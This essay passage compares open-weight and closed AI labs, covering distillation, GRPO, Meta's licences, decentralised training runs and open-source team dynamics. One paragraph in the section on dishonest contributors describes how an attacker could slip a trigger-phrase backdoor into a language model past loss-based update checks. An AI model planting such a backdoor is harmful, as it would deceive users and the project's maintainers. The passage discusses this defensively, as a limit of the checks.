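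The follower can also train on the leader's outputs, a method loosely called distillation. It sends a strong model many problems, keeps the good answers, and trains its own smaller model to predict them token by token with the usual −log *p* penalty. The answers contain detailed worked reasoning for the smaller model to imitate, whereas ordinary web text might contain only the result.

DeepSeek tried this with R1 as the teacher and several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models as students. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, one with 7 billion 55.5%, and one with 1.5 billion 28.9%.

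The extra training took very little compute. Epoch AI estimates that it required around 4 billion tokens of text. For the largest student, that comes to about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a five-thousandth of the estimate for training R1. But Alibaba had already trained that student on 18 trillion tokens, which took almost as much compute as training R1. The $100 models in Google's leaked memo were also cheap because someone else had paid for the earlier training.

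Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, or training their models on the answers of another model, in this case Claude. MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek's experiment needed. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. Distilled models also tend to have less factual knowledge than the models they were trained on, and to do better on the benchmarks their developers had in mind than on other work.

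As methods improve, everyone needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. In figures compiled by Epoch AI, GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023 and scored 126 on a general index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took little more than a quarter as much compute and scored 148. Grok 4, a closed model that the American company xAI released in July 2025, scored 147 after using perhaps 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, though the estimate for Grok 4 is speculative.

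One reason for the savings is that most large models no longer use all their parameters on every token. Developers divide parts of the network into many smaller networks, called experts, and a small component picks a few of them for each token. A model can then store a great deal of knowledge without doing much arithmetic. Muse Spark Open, a 2026 model from Meta, has 816 billion parameters but uses 42 billion for each token, so training it on a token takes about a twentieth of the operations it would take if it used them all.

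Followers can also sell their models cheaply. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. At that price, many customers will accept a model a few months behind, for reasons that have little to do with who reaches AGI first.

### Matching the leader and passing it

None of these savings would put an open-weight company ahead of the closed labs. The company can copy a method only after someone has discovered it, and it can use distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, only while a stronger model is available. If the closed labs keep their best models for their own use, distillation becomes less useful when the gap between open and closed models matters most.

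Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones faster. They divided the history of language models into three periods, which began with ordinary large models, reasoning models and agents, and timed how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. This took 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for agents, each about half the delay in the period before. But open-weight models would still trail if the delay kept halving, and a closed lab started all three periods.

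The same article contains the best evidence that an open-weight model can lead on some tests. Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests that SemiAnalysis chose for agents, even though Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3. But the SemiAnalysis team still preferred Fable for its own work, and Raschka's broader index put Kimi K3 behind by 95 days. There is little sign that an open-weight model has led overall.

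To take a lasting lead, a company with less compute would have to discover better methods faster than its rivals. DeepSeek has shown that this is possible for individual methods. One of its inventions, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the software gives attempt *i* the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean)/(standard deviation)

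where r_i is the score for that attempt, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. Earlier methods often trained a second large network to predict the score. GRPO uses the group's average instead and saves the cost of that network.

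DeepSeek published GRPO, so its richer competitors could use it as well. Epoch AI argues that this is a general problem, because a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold if both sides get the same improvement. It also points out that labs spend most of their compute on experiments, so the companies with more chips can test more ideas. Transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google. But a company short of chips has more reason to look for efficient methods, and it can take risks on small runs that a lab would not take on a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI does not rule out a breakthrough from such a company.

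The closed labs may also gain from having more users. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggests they could pull ahead by training their models directly on customer feedback. Developers see much less of this feedback when their models run on other people's computers.

The open-weight developers are behind mainly because they have fewer chips, partly as a result of American export controls on China, so not all of the gap is due to openness. A company as rich as OpenAI could in principle publish the weights of the world's best model, though Meta's example suggests why it might not want to.

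### Meta changes course twice

Meta had the money and chips to compete with the closed labs, and for a time it was the most important open-weight developer. Its Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed labs in July 2024, when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward".

Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment. According to *Life After Llama*, critics alleged that its training data included answers to benchmark questions. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer, and offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The first result was Muse Spark, a closed model released in April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as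 a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that later Muse models would be open.

Meta partly kept the promise. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a family of small models for laptops. Fortune (2026) reports that Zuckerberg argued in an accompanying 6,500-word essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. On 15 October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a much larger model that can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

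But Meta had introduced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, three days earlier. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) put Muse Wonder close behind the leading closed models on standard benchmarks, and Muse Spark Open behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which were already two or three months old. Lambert also thought Muse Spark Open was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, although Meta had already released version 1.3. Amazon's Ergo overtook Muse Spark Open as the best American open-weight model on 1 December.

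Meta now keeps its best model for itself and publishes a weaker one. This makes commercial sense because a company that is behind can win users by giving its model away, but one near the front can sell it instead. Epoch AI reports that Baidu, by contrast, opened its models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has shown signs of becoming more closed.

The terms for Muse Spark Open are also stricter than the name suggests. Meta says only that "many developers" can use it for free. Lambert lists the conditions:

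- Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- A company that deploys it and takes in more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate licence.
- Users must accept Meta's rules on what they may do with it, which is enough to disqualify it as open source.

In a Harvard lecture five days later, Lambert described the $20 million threshold more narrowly, as a rule for businesses that run the model for others. Companies can use the model freely for internal research. No court has tested the licence, and Lambert expects many people to ignore it. Its conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether another developer can safely train a rival model on those outputs.

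## Can volunteers pool enough computing power?

DeepSeek and Moonshot have fewer chips than the American labs, but most open communities have hardly any. Decentralised training might help these communities, by letting people in many places lend their computers to train one model over ordinary internet links. Volunteers used a simpler version to match a closed lab at chess. The largest decentralised run for a language model has used about a thousandth of the training compute of a leading closed model.

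### Leela Chess Zero

In December 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. DeepMind described the method but did not release the program. Gary Linscott, a developer of the conventional chess engine Stockfish, led a public effort to rebuild it as Leela Chess Zero, which appeared in January 2018. The new program used code from Leela Zero, a copy of DeepMind's Go program built by volunteers. Leela Zero's author, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, had estimated that one ordinary computer would need about 1,700 years to repeat DeepMind's Go training.

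A volunteer's computer downloads the current neural network, has it play games against itself, and uploads the games. A central server trains the network on everyone's games to better predict good moves and likely winners, then sends out the new version.

No game depends on any other, so the volunteers' computers never have to wait for each other. A slow computer just plays fewer games, and if its owner switches it off, the project loses one unfinished game. Playing the games is also most of the computing. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate games for AlphaZero and only 64, of a newer type, to train the network.

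Leela's volunteers were far slower than DeepMind. AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million games it played in nine hours. The volunteers eventually produced about a million games a day, and at that rate they needed six weeks to play 44 million. But by July 2022 they had played more than 1.5 billion.

In February 2019, Leela lost the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship to Stockfish by 50.5 to 49.5. It beat Stockfish in the next final, in May, by 53.5 to 46.5. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so nobody can play it against Leela. But Leela had very probably become the stronger program, because the Stockfish it beat was much better than the version AlphaZero had beaten.

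Leela is the best example of what Goertzel predicted in 2016, an open project overtaking a rich company at a hard AI problem. But DeepMind had invented the method, and Leela's developers soon adopted the further details it published in December 2018. DeepMind had also stopped competing at chess, which OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to do with language models.

### Why language models are harder

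When many machines train one language model in the usual way, each has a copy of the network and computes corrections to the weights from its own batch of text. At every step, the machines must average their corrections to keep the copies identical, and none can continue until this exchange is finished.

At each step in training a model with 10 billion parameters, a machine has to send 10 billion corrections. At 2 bytes each, they total 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. Sending them takes 0.4 seconds on a data-centre link that carries 400 gigabits a second, but 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes, on a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second. Over a run of 100,000 steps, sending the data from home would take about five years.

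If the machines exchange corrections only once every 100 steps and use 1 byte for each number, each exchange takes 800 seconds, or an average of 8 seconds per step. This cuts the five years to about nine days.

Larger models make the problem worse. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. One ordinary exchange would take eight days, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

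### How DiLoCo works

Machines can't simply skip 99 exchanges out of 100, because their copies of the network would drift apart. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team published a way to bring the copies back together, called DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication" training:

1. All participants start with the same weights, θ.
2. Each trains its own copy on different text for a fixed number of steps, such as 100, without contacting the others.
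3. Each participant *i* subtracts its new weights, θ_i, from the old ones and sends the differences to the others.
4. They average the differences and use the result to update the shared weights.
5. Everyone starts the next round from the updated weights.

In its simplest form, the update is

θ_new = θ − α × average(θ − θ_i)

where α sets the size of the change. Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and four participants finish the round with 0.40, 0.42, 0.44 and 0.46. The differences average 0.07, so if α is 1, the new shared weight is 0.43. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which means that the update includes part of the change from earlier rounds.

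*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reported that eight groups of machines trained a model as well as the usual method while communicating 500 times less. Later work found that training this way becomes less efficient as more participants join. Each participant trains its own copy of the model, and if one's text pushes a weight up while another's pushes it down, averaging the copies cancels some of what both learned. Epoch AI cites a study in which going from one participant to eight was like losing a third of the training compute. It roughly extrapolates that a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a data centre to produce an equally good model.

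Newer versions send even less data. SparseLoCo, which the start-up Covenant AI helped to develop, divides the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each. Each value takes 2 bits and its position in the block takes 12, so each block takes 896 bits. Sending the whole block at the usual 32 bits per number would take 131,072 bits, 146 times as many. Each participant keeps most of what it did not send and adds it to the next round's differences, so a small but persistent change eventually grows large enough to send.

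All these methods require every participant to hold the whole model in memory, which is a serious limitation for hobbyists. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state, so a 10-billion-parameter model needs about 160 gigabytes. A high-end gaming card has 24 or 32 gigabytes.

### Who supplied the computers

The table lists the main attempts to train a language model from scratch over the internet. The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

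| Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Approved contributors, with up to 14 servers of eight H100 chips |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, March 2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 over the run and up to 20 at a time, normally with eight B200 chips each |
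| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 330 outside machines over the run and about 60 at a time, plus the company's own |

Prime Intellect presented INTELLECT-1 as a step towards "open source AGI" in *INTELLECT-1 Release*. The participants' servers trained the model separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent around eight minutes exchanging results. The model scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Meta's Llama 2 7B, which was smaller but had trained on twice as much text, scored 45.3%. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) acknowledges that the model lagged behind the best models of the time, which had trained on about ten times as much text as INTELLECT-1.

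Nous Research built a network called Psyche, which uses a blockchain to coordinate participants while their computers exchange updates directly. The company's *Democratizing AI* promises that anyone will be able to take part, but contributors to the network's first large model, Consilience, needed approval. The version of Consilience that Covenant AI later tested scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called Consilience the largest distributed training run to date and said the company was now moving "from provability to performance".

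Psyche has done better at improving existing models. Nous started with a 36-billion-parameter model by the Chinese company ByteDance and trained it into Hermes 4.3 twice, once on Psyche and once in the ordinary way. According to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, the Psyche version scored higher on a set of tests. The 24 machines on Psyche together processed 144,000 tokens a second. By the six-operations rule, each sustained about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, several times what a gaming card can do, so these were not hobbyists' PCs either.

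Covenant-72B was the first of the large runs to let anyone with suitable hardware join without approval. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for only 70 seconds. The model trained on about half as many tokens as Meta's Llama 2 70B but scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2. It did slightly worse on some other tests. This is a good result, though Llama 2 was almost three years old by then and better training text was publicly available.

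The requirement for "suitable hardware" excluded nearly all hobbyists. A server with eight B200 chips costs several hundred thousand dollars, and renting one at $3 per chip-hour would cost $576 a day. Covenant AI therefore rewarded participants with tokens through the blockchain network Bittensor. SingularityNET also pays people with tokens, but for finished AI services rather than for helping to train one model.

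### Dividing the model among gaming cards

Pluralis Research enabled people whose computers have less memory to take part by dividing Pluralis-8B into seven consecutive stages, each with four to six of the model's 32 layers. Each machine holds one stage, processes a piece of text and passes the result to a machine with the next stage. After the last stage, corrections travel back through the same machines.

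This creates more traffic between the stages. For a passage of 4,096 tokens, a stage would normally pass on 5,120 numbers per token, or 671 megabits in all, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits a second. Pluralis designed the network so that about 51 numbers per token are enough to reconstruct all 5,120, which cuts the traffic a hundredfold. Several machines hold copies of each stage, and every 20 steps they average a random 5% of their weights while training continues.

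*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the 40-day run, during which outside machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping it. For each unit of theoretical chip capacity, the system processed 63% as many tokens as a data centre training a similar model. Its loss stayed slightly above that of a data-centre comparison run, which covered less than half as many steps. Both runs used the compressed design, so the comparison does not show how much the compression itself reduced quality.

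At least for a model of this size, more people wanted to help than the system could take. Pluralis admitted about 60 outside machines at a time. It received applications from 612 internet addresses and accepted only 208, typically after a wait of almost six hours.

Many of the volunteers may not have been ordinary hobbyists. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory, perhaps ten times as much as a good gaming PC, so many of the outside machines were probably rented servers, even though 55% of them had a gaming card (an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090). The rest had workstation or data-centre cards.

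Pluralis also supplied a good deal of the computing power. Its own machines ran all of the first and last stages, which made up 30% of the pooled capacity, and four copies of each stage in between. On paper, the combined capacity equalled about 40 H100 chips. Allowing for the lower efficiency, renting data-centre chips to do the same work would have cost about $50,000, at $2 per chip-hour.

Larger models suit this method better in one respect. Doubling the width of the network doubles the data the machines have to send but roughly quadruples the computing they have to do, so they spend less of their time waiting. A much larger model, however, would need more stages or bigger machines, which would make it harder to coordinate.

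Avraham and colleagues hope to develop the system so that no participant can extract the complete weights. The people who trained a model could then charge for its use and share the income, which would give them a reason to contribute. But the model would be less open than Kimi K3 or Llama, since nobody could download it. The hobbyist project CrowdGPT is closer to the Linux ideal. It published *Crowd-v1*, a design for a model of about 657 million parameters, under the MIT licence with random weights for volunteers to train. The model is about a thirteenth the size of Pluralis-8B.

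### A return to Leela's method

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among computers than training on text, because the model's attempts at a problem don't depend on each other, just as Leela's chess games don't. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how Prime Intellect divided the work this way to improve QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Contributors' machines generated the attempts, and central machines that the company trusted updated the weights.

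More than 800 machines took part, according to Epoch AI. They could use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so training did not have to stop while they downloaded new weights. The company also discarded any problem on which all the attempts had earned the same score, because in GRPO, the method described in the previous section, every advantage would then be zero and the model would learn nothing. Contributors therefore had to generate more attempts, and they used four times as much compute as the central machines.

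The growing importance of reinforcement learning therefore helps decentralised projects. But they still need a capable model to start with, and INTELLECT-2's came from a company. Contributors also need enough memory to run the model. At 2 bytes per parameter, a model the size of QwQ-32B takes up 64 gigabytes. Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter.

Prime Intellect trained its next model, *INTELLECT-3* (2025), in one place. It started from a model by Z.ai and trained it further on a cluster of 512 data-centre chips. INTELLECT-3 has 106 billion parameters. The company had called for open-source AGI through community training, but Palazzolo's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* now describes it as a "neocloud", a company that rents out AI computing, and reports that investors valued it at $1 billion in July 2026.

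### Faulty and dishonest contributors

A public project has to assume that some machines will fail and some people will cheat, especially if the project pays them. Leela Chess Zero could tolerate a few bad training games among millions. A false update to a language model is more dangerous because it can change every weight at once.

Covenant AI used a program called Gauntlet to test participants' updates. Gauntlet measures the model's loss on a small sample of text, applies one participant's update, and measures the loss again. If the loss falls, the update was probably useful. Gauntlet tests only some participants in each round but keeps a running ranking of them all, so one lucky result has little effect on a participant's rank.

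Gauntlet also tries to detect participants who copy others' work. Each participant has to train on assigned text, so their update should reduce the loss more on that text than on other text. For example, it might reduce the loss from 2.500 to 2.496 on the assigned text but only to 2.498 on other text. If the update helps more on other text, the participant gets a negative score. Gauntlet also scales down unusually large updates so that no participant can dominate the average. About 24 participants submitted updates in a typical round, and the system used about 17 of those updates.

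These checks are good at catching broken machines and lazy copying, but may miss a careful attacker. Someone could submit an update that lowers the loss on ordinary text and also teaches the model to misbehave when it sees a rare phrase. A small sample of text would be unlikely to contain that phrase.

Prime Intellect could check contributions to INTELLECT-2 more easily because contributors sent text rather than changes to the weights. Each contributor also sent a compact fingerprint of the network's internal calculations. A checking machine could run the finished text through the model and compare fingerprints, which is much faster than generating the text one token at a time.

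Pluralis relied more on controlling who could join. A company server checked each machine's hardware, its connection, and whether its copy of the software was unmodified. The system removed any machine that failed to complete two out of three exchanges. Avraham and colleagues call the run "permissionless" because anyone could apply, but the company still controlled admission.

### A thousandfold gap

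In December 2025, Epoch AI found that Grok 4, one of the largest closed models at the time, had used about 1,000 times as much training compute as the largest decentralised runs. The gap is about as large for Covenant-72B, which was already in training. At the chip speed and price used earlier for a 100-billion-parameter model, training Covenant-72B would have cost about $660,000, compared with the illustrative $650 million for GPT-6 Astra.

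Epoch AI found that decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest runs overall grew about fivefold, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. It calculated that the gap would close in about five and a half years if both trends continued. To close a thousandfold gap in three years, decentralised runs would need to grow 50-fold a year.

Volunteer projects may not even keep increasing their computing power at the earlier rate. Covenant-72B used no more compute than Epoch AI had already counted for the largest runs of 2025, and Pluralis-8B used less than a tenth as much as Covenant-72B. Growing quickly is easy from a very small start but much harder once each increase requires thousands of additional expensive chips.

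Epoch AI looked at two older networks to judge how large a decentralised run could become:

- **Folding@home**, whose volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, reached a peak of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. In 100 days at that speed, a network could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train GPT-4.
- **Bitcoin** pays people to run its network, which has about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money could buy a data centre capable of a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, more than any model had used by the end of 2025.

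Neither comparison is exact. Protein simulations can be split up as easily as chess games, and Bitcoin's specialised machines cannot train a neural network. But the roughly 150-fold difference in the two networks' capacity suggests that payment matters far more than goodwill. Epoch AI concluded that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but were unlikely to catch up this decade.

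The world has enough chips. Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centre had less than 2% of all AI computing power, and some of the rest is idle at any time. Owners would need a reason to lend their chips to an open project instead of renting them to someone who pays more.

Closed labs can also use the methods that make decentralised training possible. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that these methods let large companies spread one training run across several distant data centres. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI outlines a run across a dozen sites that would use 10 gigawatts of power, though it expects companies to build bigger single sites first. A company training across its own sites would own all the machines, connect them with fast private links and not need to check for cheating.

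## What does openness cost in focus, and what does secrecy cost?

As more people join a software project, they spend more time keeping each other informed, much as machines in decentralised training spend more time waiting for each other when they exchange more data. An open project also has little control over who joins or what they choose to do. A closed lab controls both, but it loses the help and criticism of outsiders.

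### Brooks's law

The software engineer Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in 1975 that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Newcomers need time to learn the system, and the people who teach them fall behind on their own work. Everyone also has more colleagues to coordinate with. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people form 45 pairs and 100 people form 4,950. If each pair needed half an hour a week, each member of the group of 10 would spend four and a half hours a week on coordination, while each member of the group of 100 would spend almost 50 hours, leaving no time in a normal working week to write code.

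Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification", and large projects avoid most of this communication overhead by dividing their software into modules. If the 100 people form ten teams of ten and only the team leaders talk to other teams, each team has 45 pairs and the leaders have another 45. That makes 495 pairs, a tenth of the original 4,950. Linux also has maintainers with a final say over each part. Two people who disagree about a network driver need to convince its maintainer, and the other 2,000 developers can ignore the argument.

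Modules work well when people know what each one should do. Someone writing a new Linux file system knows that programs will need to open, read and save files. Nobody knows which parts a general intelligence needs, so any division of the work is a guess. If the guess is wrong, several teams may do good work on parts that do not belong together. To change the boundary between two parts, the teams then have to negotiate again and write new code on both sides. When Goertzel's team redesigned the AtomSpace for Hyperon, for example, they also had to adapt the reasoning and attention methods that used it.

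People who train neural networks have no specification for intelligence either, but they can use the loss as a shared measure of progress. If a new training method lowers the loss, colleagues can adopt it before anyone agrees on why it works. Many people can therefore search for better methods at the same time, whereas OpenCog's developers had to agree on a theory.

Studies of open-source projects disagree about how much Brooks's law matters. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argued that doubling a team can more than double its output. In *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues assembled a large collection of GitHub projects to investigate why similar studies had reached opposite conclusions. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), a replication study, reports that the 2022 models consistently showed lower individual productivity in larger teams, whichever measure of productivity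 was used.

Team size may explain some of the disagreement. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study of projects with fewer than 20 contributors, in which output grew faster than the team, though the advantage began to shrink above ten members. It also describes evidence that teams are more productive when a few developers do most of the work and incorporate occasional contributions from the rest. Brooks recommended something similar, a "surgical team" in which assistants support one expert.

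A project can produce more by adding people even if each person becomes less productive. If 10 people produce 10 units of work each and 100 people produce 4 each, the larger group produces four times as much. But these studies mostly measure activity, such as the number of changes to the code. They don't measure whether a team is building the right thing, which is the harder question for an AGI project.

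### How few people do the work

Even large open projects depend on a small share of their contributors. *Bursts and Triggers* (Qarkaxhija, Capraro and colleagues, 2025) covers 51 projects with at least 50 contributors each. On average, the most active tenth of developers made 77% of the commits.

Work on smaller projects is even more concentrated. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) covers almost 190 million projects and merges the different names and email addresses a person may use. About 84% of the projects have a single developer. In roughly 78% of the others, one person made at least half the commits. The most active developer in OpenCog's main code collection made about 46% of its commits, so it depended slightly less on one person than most shared projects do.

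A software project's truck factor is the number of developers whose loss would put it in serious trouble, named for the risk that a truck might hit them. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) estimated it for 1,932 popular GitHub projects by finding the smallest group of developers who were the main contributors to at least half the files. The truck factor was one in 57% of the projects and two in another 25%. In 315 projects, all of these core developers left at some point, most often within the first two years. Only 128 of those projects survived by attracting new core developers, and 86% of the survivors did so with just one new person.

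*Myth* (2024) challenges the belief that losing core developers is a critical problem. It cites a study of 18 projects in which every core developer took at least one break and 45% stopped contributing for a year or more, but those who abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of returning. Departures are therefore often temporary, but a long absence may hurt a research project more than an ordinary software project, because the person who left may be the only one who understands what the unfinished code was meant to do.

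Avelino and colleagues also surveyed 33 developers who had rescued projects. They did so mainly because they used the software themselves, and their main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code. An unfinished AGI has hardly any users, so the project has to rely on people who believe in the idea.

### Free riders and side quests

Free riders use a project without contributing to it. Willison (2024) quotes a Harvard Business School estimate that widely used open-source software would cost about $4.15 billion to write but is worth about $8.8 trillion to the firms that use it. The Decoder's *Study* reports that nearly 3,000 developers, or 5% of the total, produced 96% of that value.

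Copying software takes nothing away from its authors, so free riding does little harm as long as someone maintains the code. Avelino and colleagues cite OpenSSL, an encryption library that two-thirds of all web servers used. It had a single maintainer until 2014, when a serious bug called Heartbleed was discovered that affected millions of sites. For an open AGI project, the free riders might include the labs it was trying to beat. OpenCog had the opposite problem, because the leading labs showed little interest in its methods.

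Volunteers also work on what interests them, and stop when their lives change. *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025) quotes an AI engineer whose company relied on a deep-learning annotation tool that nobody maintained after its developer graduated. Eventually the tool would install only with a list of software versions saved on the engineer's own computer. OpenCog's GitHub page shows how widely interests can spread. It lists 90 code repositories, including unfinished experimental programs for representing molecules, extracting structure from images and connecting the AtomSpace to ordinary databases. Some may be good ideas, but the project had too few developers to finish them all.

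Paying people gives a project more control over their time, but whoever provides the money often has another goal. OpenCog describes its work on robots, finance and genomics as "side quests". Closed labs do commercial work too, but OpenAI's customers pay for the same models that the company is trying to make more intelligent, whereas OpenCog's clients usually paid for other work.

A fork can divide a small community further. If 20 developers split into two equal groups, each group has half the labour, and both have to fix any bug in the code they share. But the number of pairs of developers within the same group falls from 190 to 90, and the two groups can test different ideas without long arguments first. That could be a good use of people when nobody knows which design is right. The two versions of the AtomSpace may be useful in this way, though each has few developers.

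A project can depend on its founder even when its code is open. Anyone could copy OpenCog, but continuing CogPrime meant understanding a design that Goertzel had developed over many years and deciding for themselves when it was wrong. Closed projects can have the same problem, as Cyc did with Lenat. But OpenAI replaced Sutskever as chief scientist and kept improving its models, partly because many people in the field understood its method.

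### Hatta's replacement for share-alike licences

Linux's share-alike licence, an approach free-software developers call copyleft, limits one kind of free riding. Hatta argues that copyleft will not work for AI because it depends on people being able to rebuild a program from its source, which they can't do with a trained model. AI has also made it easy to escape the licence by rewriting the program.

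Hatta's example is chardet, a library that identifies how a text file encodes its characters. In March 2026 its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, used an AI coding agent to rewrite it in about five working days and replaced its copyleft licence with the permissive MIT licence. One analysis found that less than 1.3% of the structure overlapped with earlier versions. Mark Pilgrim, the original author, objected that Blanchard knew the old code too well for the rewrite to be independent. The dispute had not reached a court when Hatta described it.

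Hatta proposes reproducible builds as a substitute. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same declared inputs gets an identical file, bit for bit. Debian's developers already use this method to detect tampering with ordinary programs. An AGI developer would have to:

- publish the exact training data, code and settings;
- make training give the same result each time;
- specify the hardware, or supply software that removes the differences between machines;
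- let independent organisations repeat at least part of the work.

If the AGI could improve itself, it would also need a permanent, signed log of every change to its code and data. Hatta's strictest requirement is that the system stay reproducible after each change. Hatta presents this as a research goal because no proposed design clearly meets it.

One difficulty is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. A server running a language model may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling, so the same question can get different answers. In 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab kept the order constant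 and got identical output from a small model 1,000 times in a row, but the system lost about 61.5% of its throughput. Another team later reduced the loss to about 34%.

Reproducible builds would help outsiders check a model but would not stop free riding. A project that followed Hatta's rules would give its rivals a complete recipe without requiring them to share what they did with it. Closed labs also have no reason to adopt the rules voluntarily. Hatta suggests that governments impose the four requirements listed above on AGI used in public procurement, defence and safety-critical medicine.

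Checking the largest models would be expensive, since a full check means training the model again. Hatta accepts that this is unrealistic for now, and would start with small models and let inspectors repeat only samples of a training run. The rules could also favour big companies that can afford to comply, so Hatta would make the rules stricter for larger models.

### Research that nobody else can see

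Labs that hide their results have to repeat each other's experiments. If six labs each spend $5 million discovering that an idea does not work, five of them have spent a total of $25 million on a result they could have read in a paper. DeepMind spared its rivals some of this duplication in 2022 by publishing what it had learned about balancing model size against the amount of training text.

DeepMind has since become more cautious. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that in 2025 it introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) quotes scientists' complaints, reported by the Financial Times, that extra bureaucracy was making it harder to publish. Six months is a long time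 when the best open-weight model is only about three months behind. Still, rivals often rediscover a secret method quickly, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models, which means that much of the harm from secrecy is delay.

Publication figures are consistent with companies holding back more of their research. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that corporate papers on generative AI receive far more citations on average than academic ones, so other researchers may lose a lot when companies publish less.

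The papers that do appear are more open than before. Coakley and colleagues found that the proportion sharing both code and data rose from 11% to 64%. They also found that since 2018, papers with industry authors have tended to document their experiments more fully than purely academic ones. This may be because companies now publish mainly work that no longer gives them an advantage.

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers with reproducible results rose from 28% to 64%. They assumed that 86% of papers with open code and data could be reproduced, and 33% of those with open data alone. In 2024 these groups made up 64% and 27% of all papers, which gives 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33, or about 0.64. But the estimate is very rough, because the 86% comes from only seven papers, six of which were successfully replicated. It also excludes work that labs never publish.

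### Checks and careers

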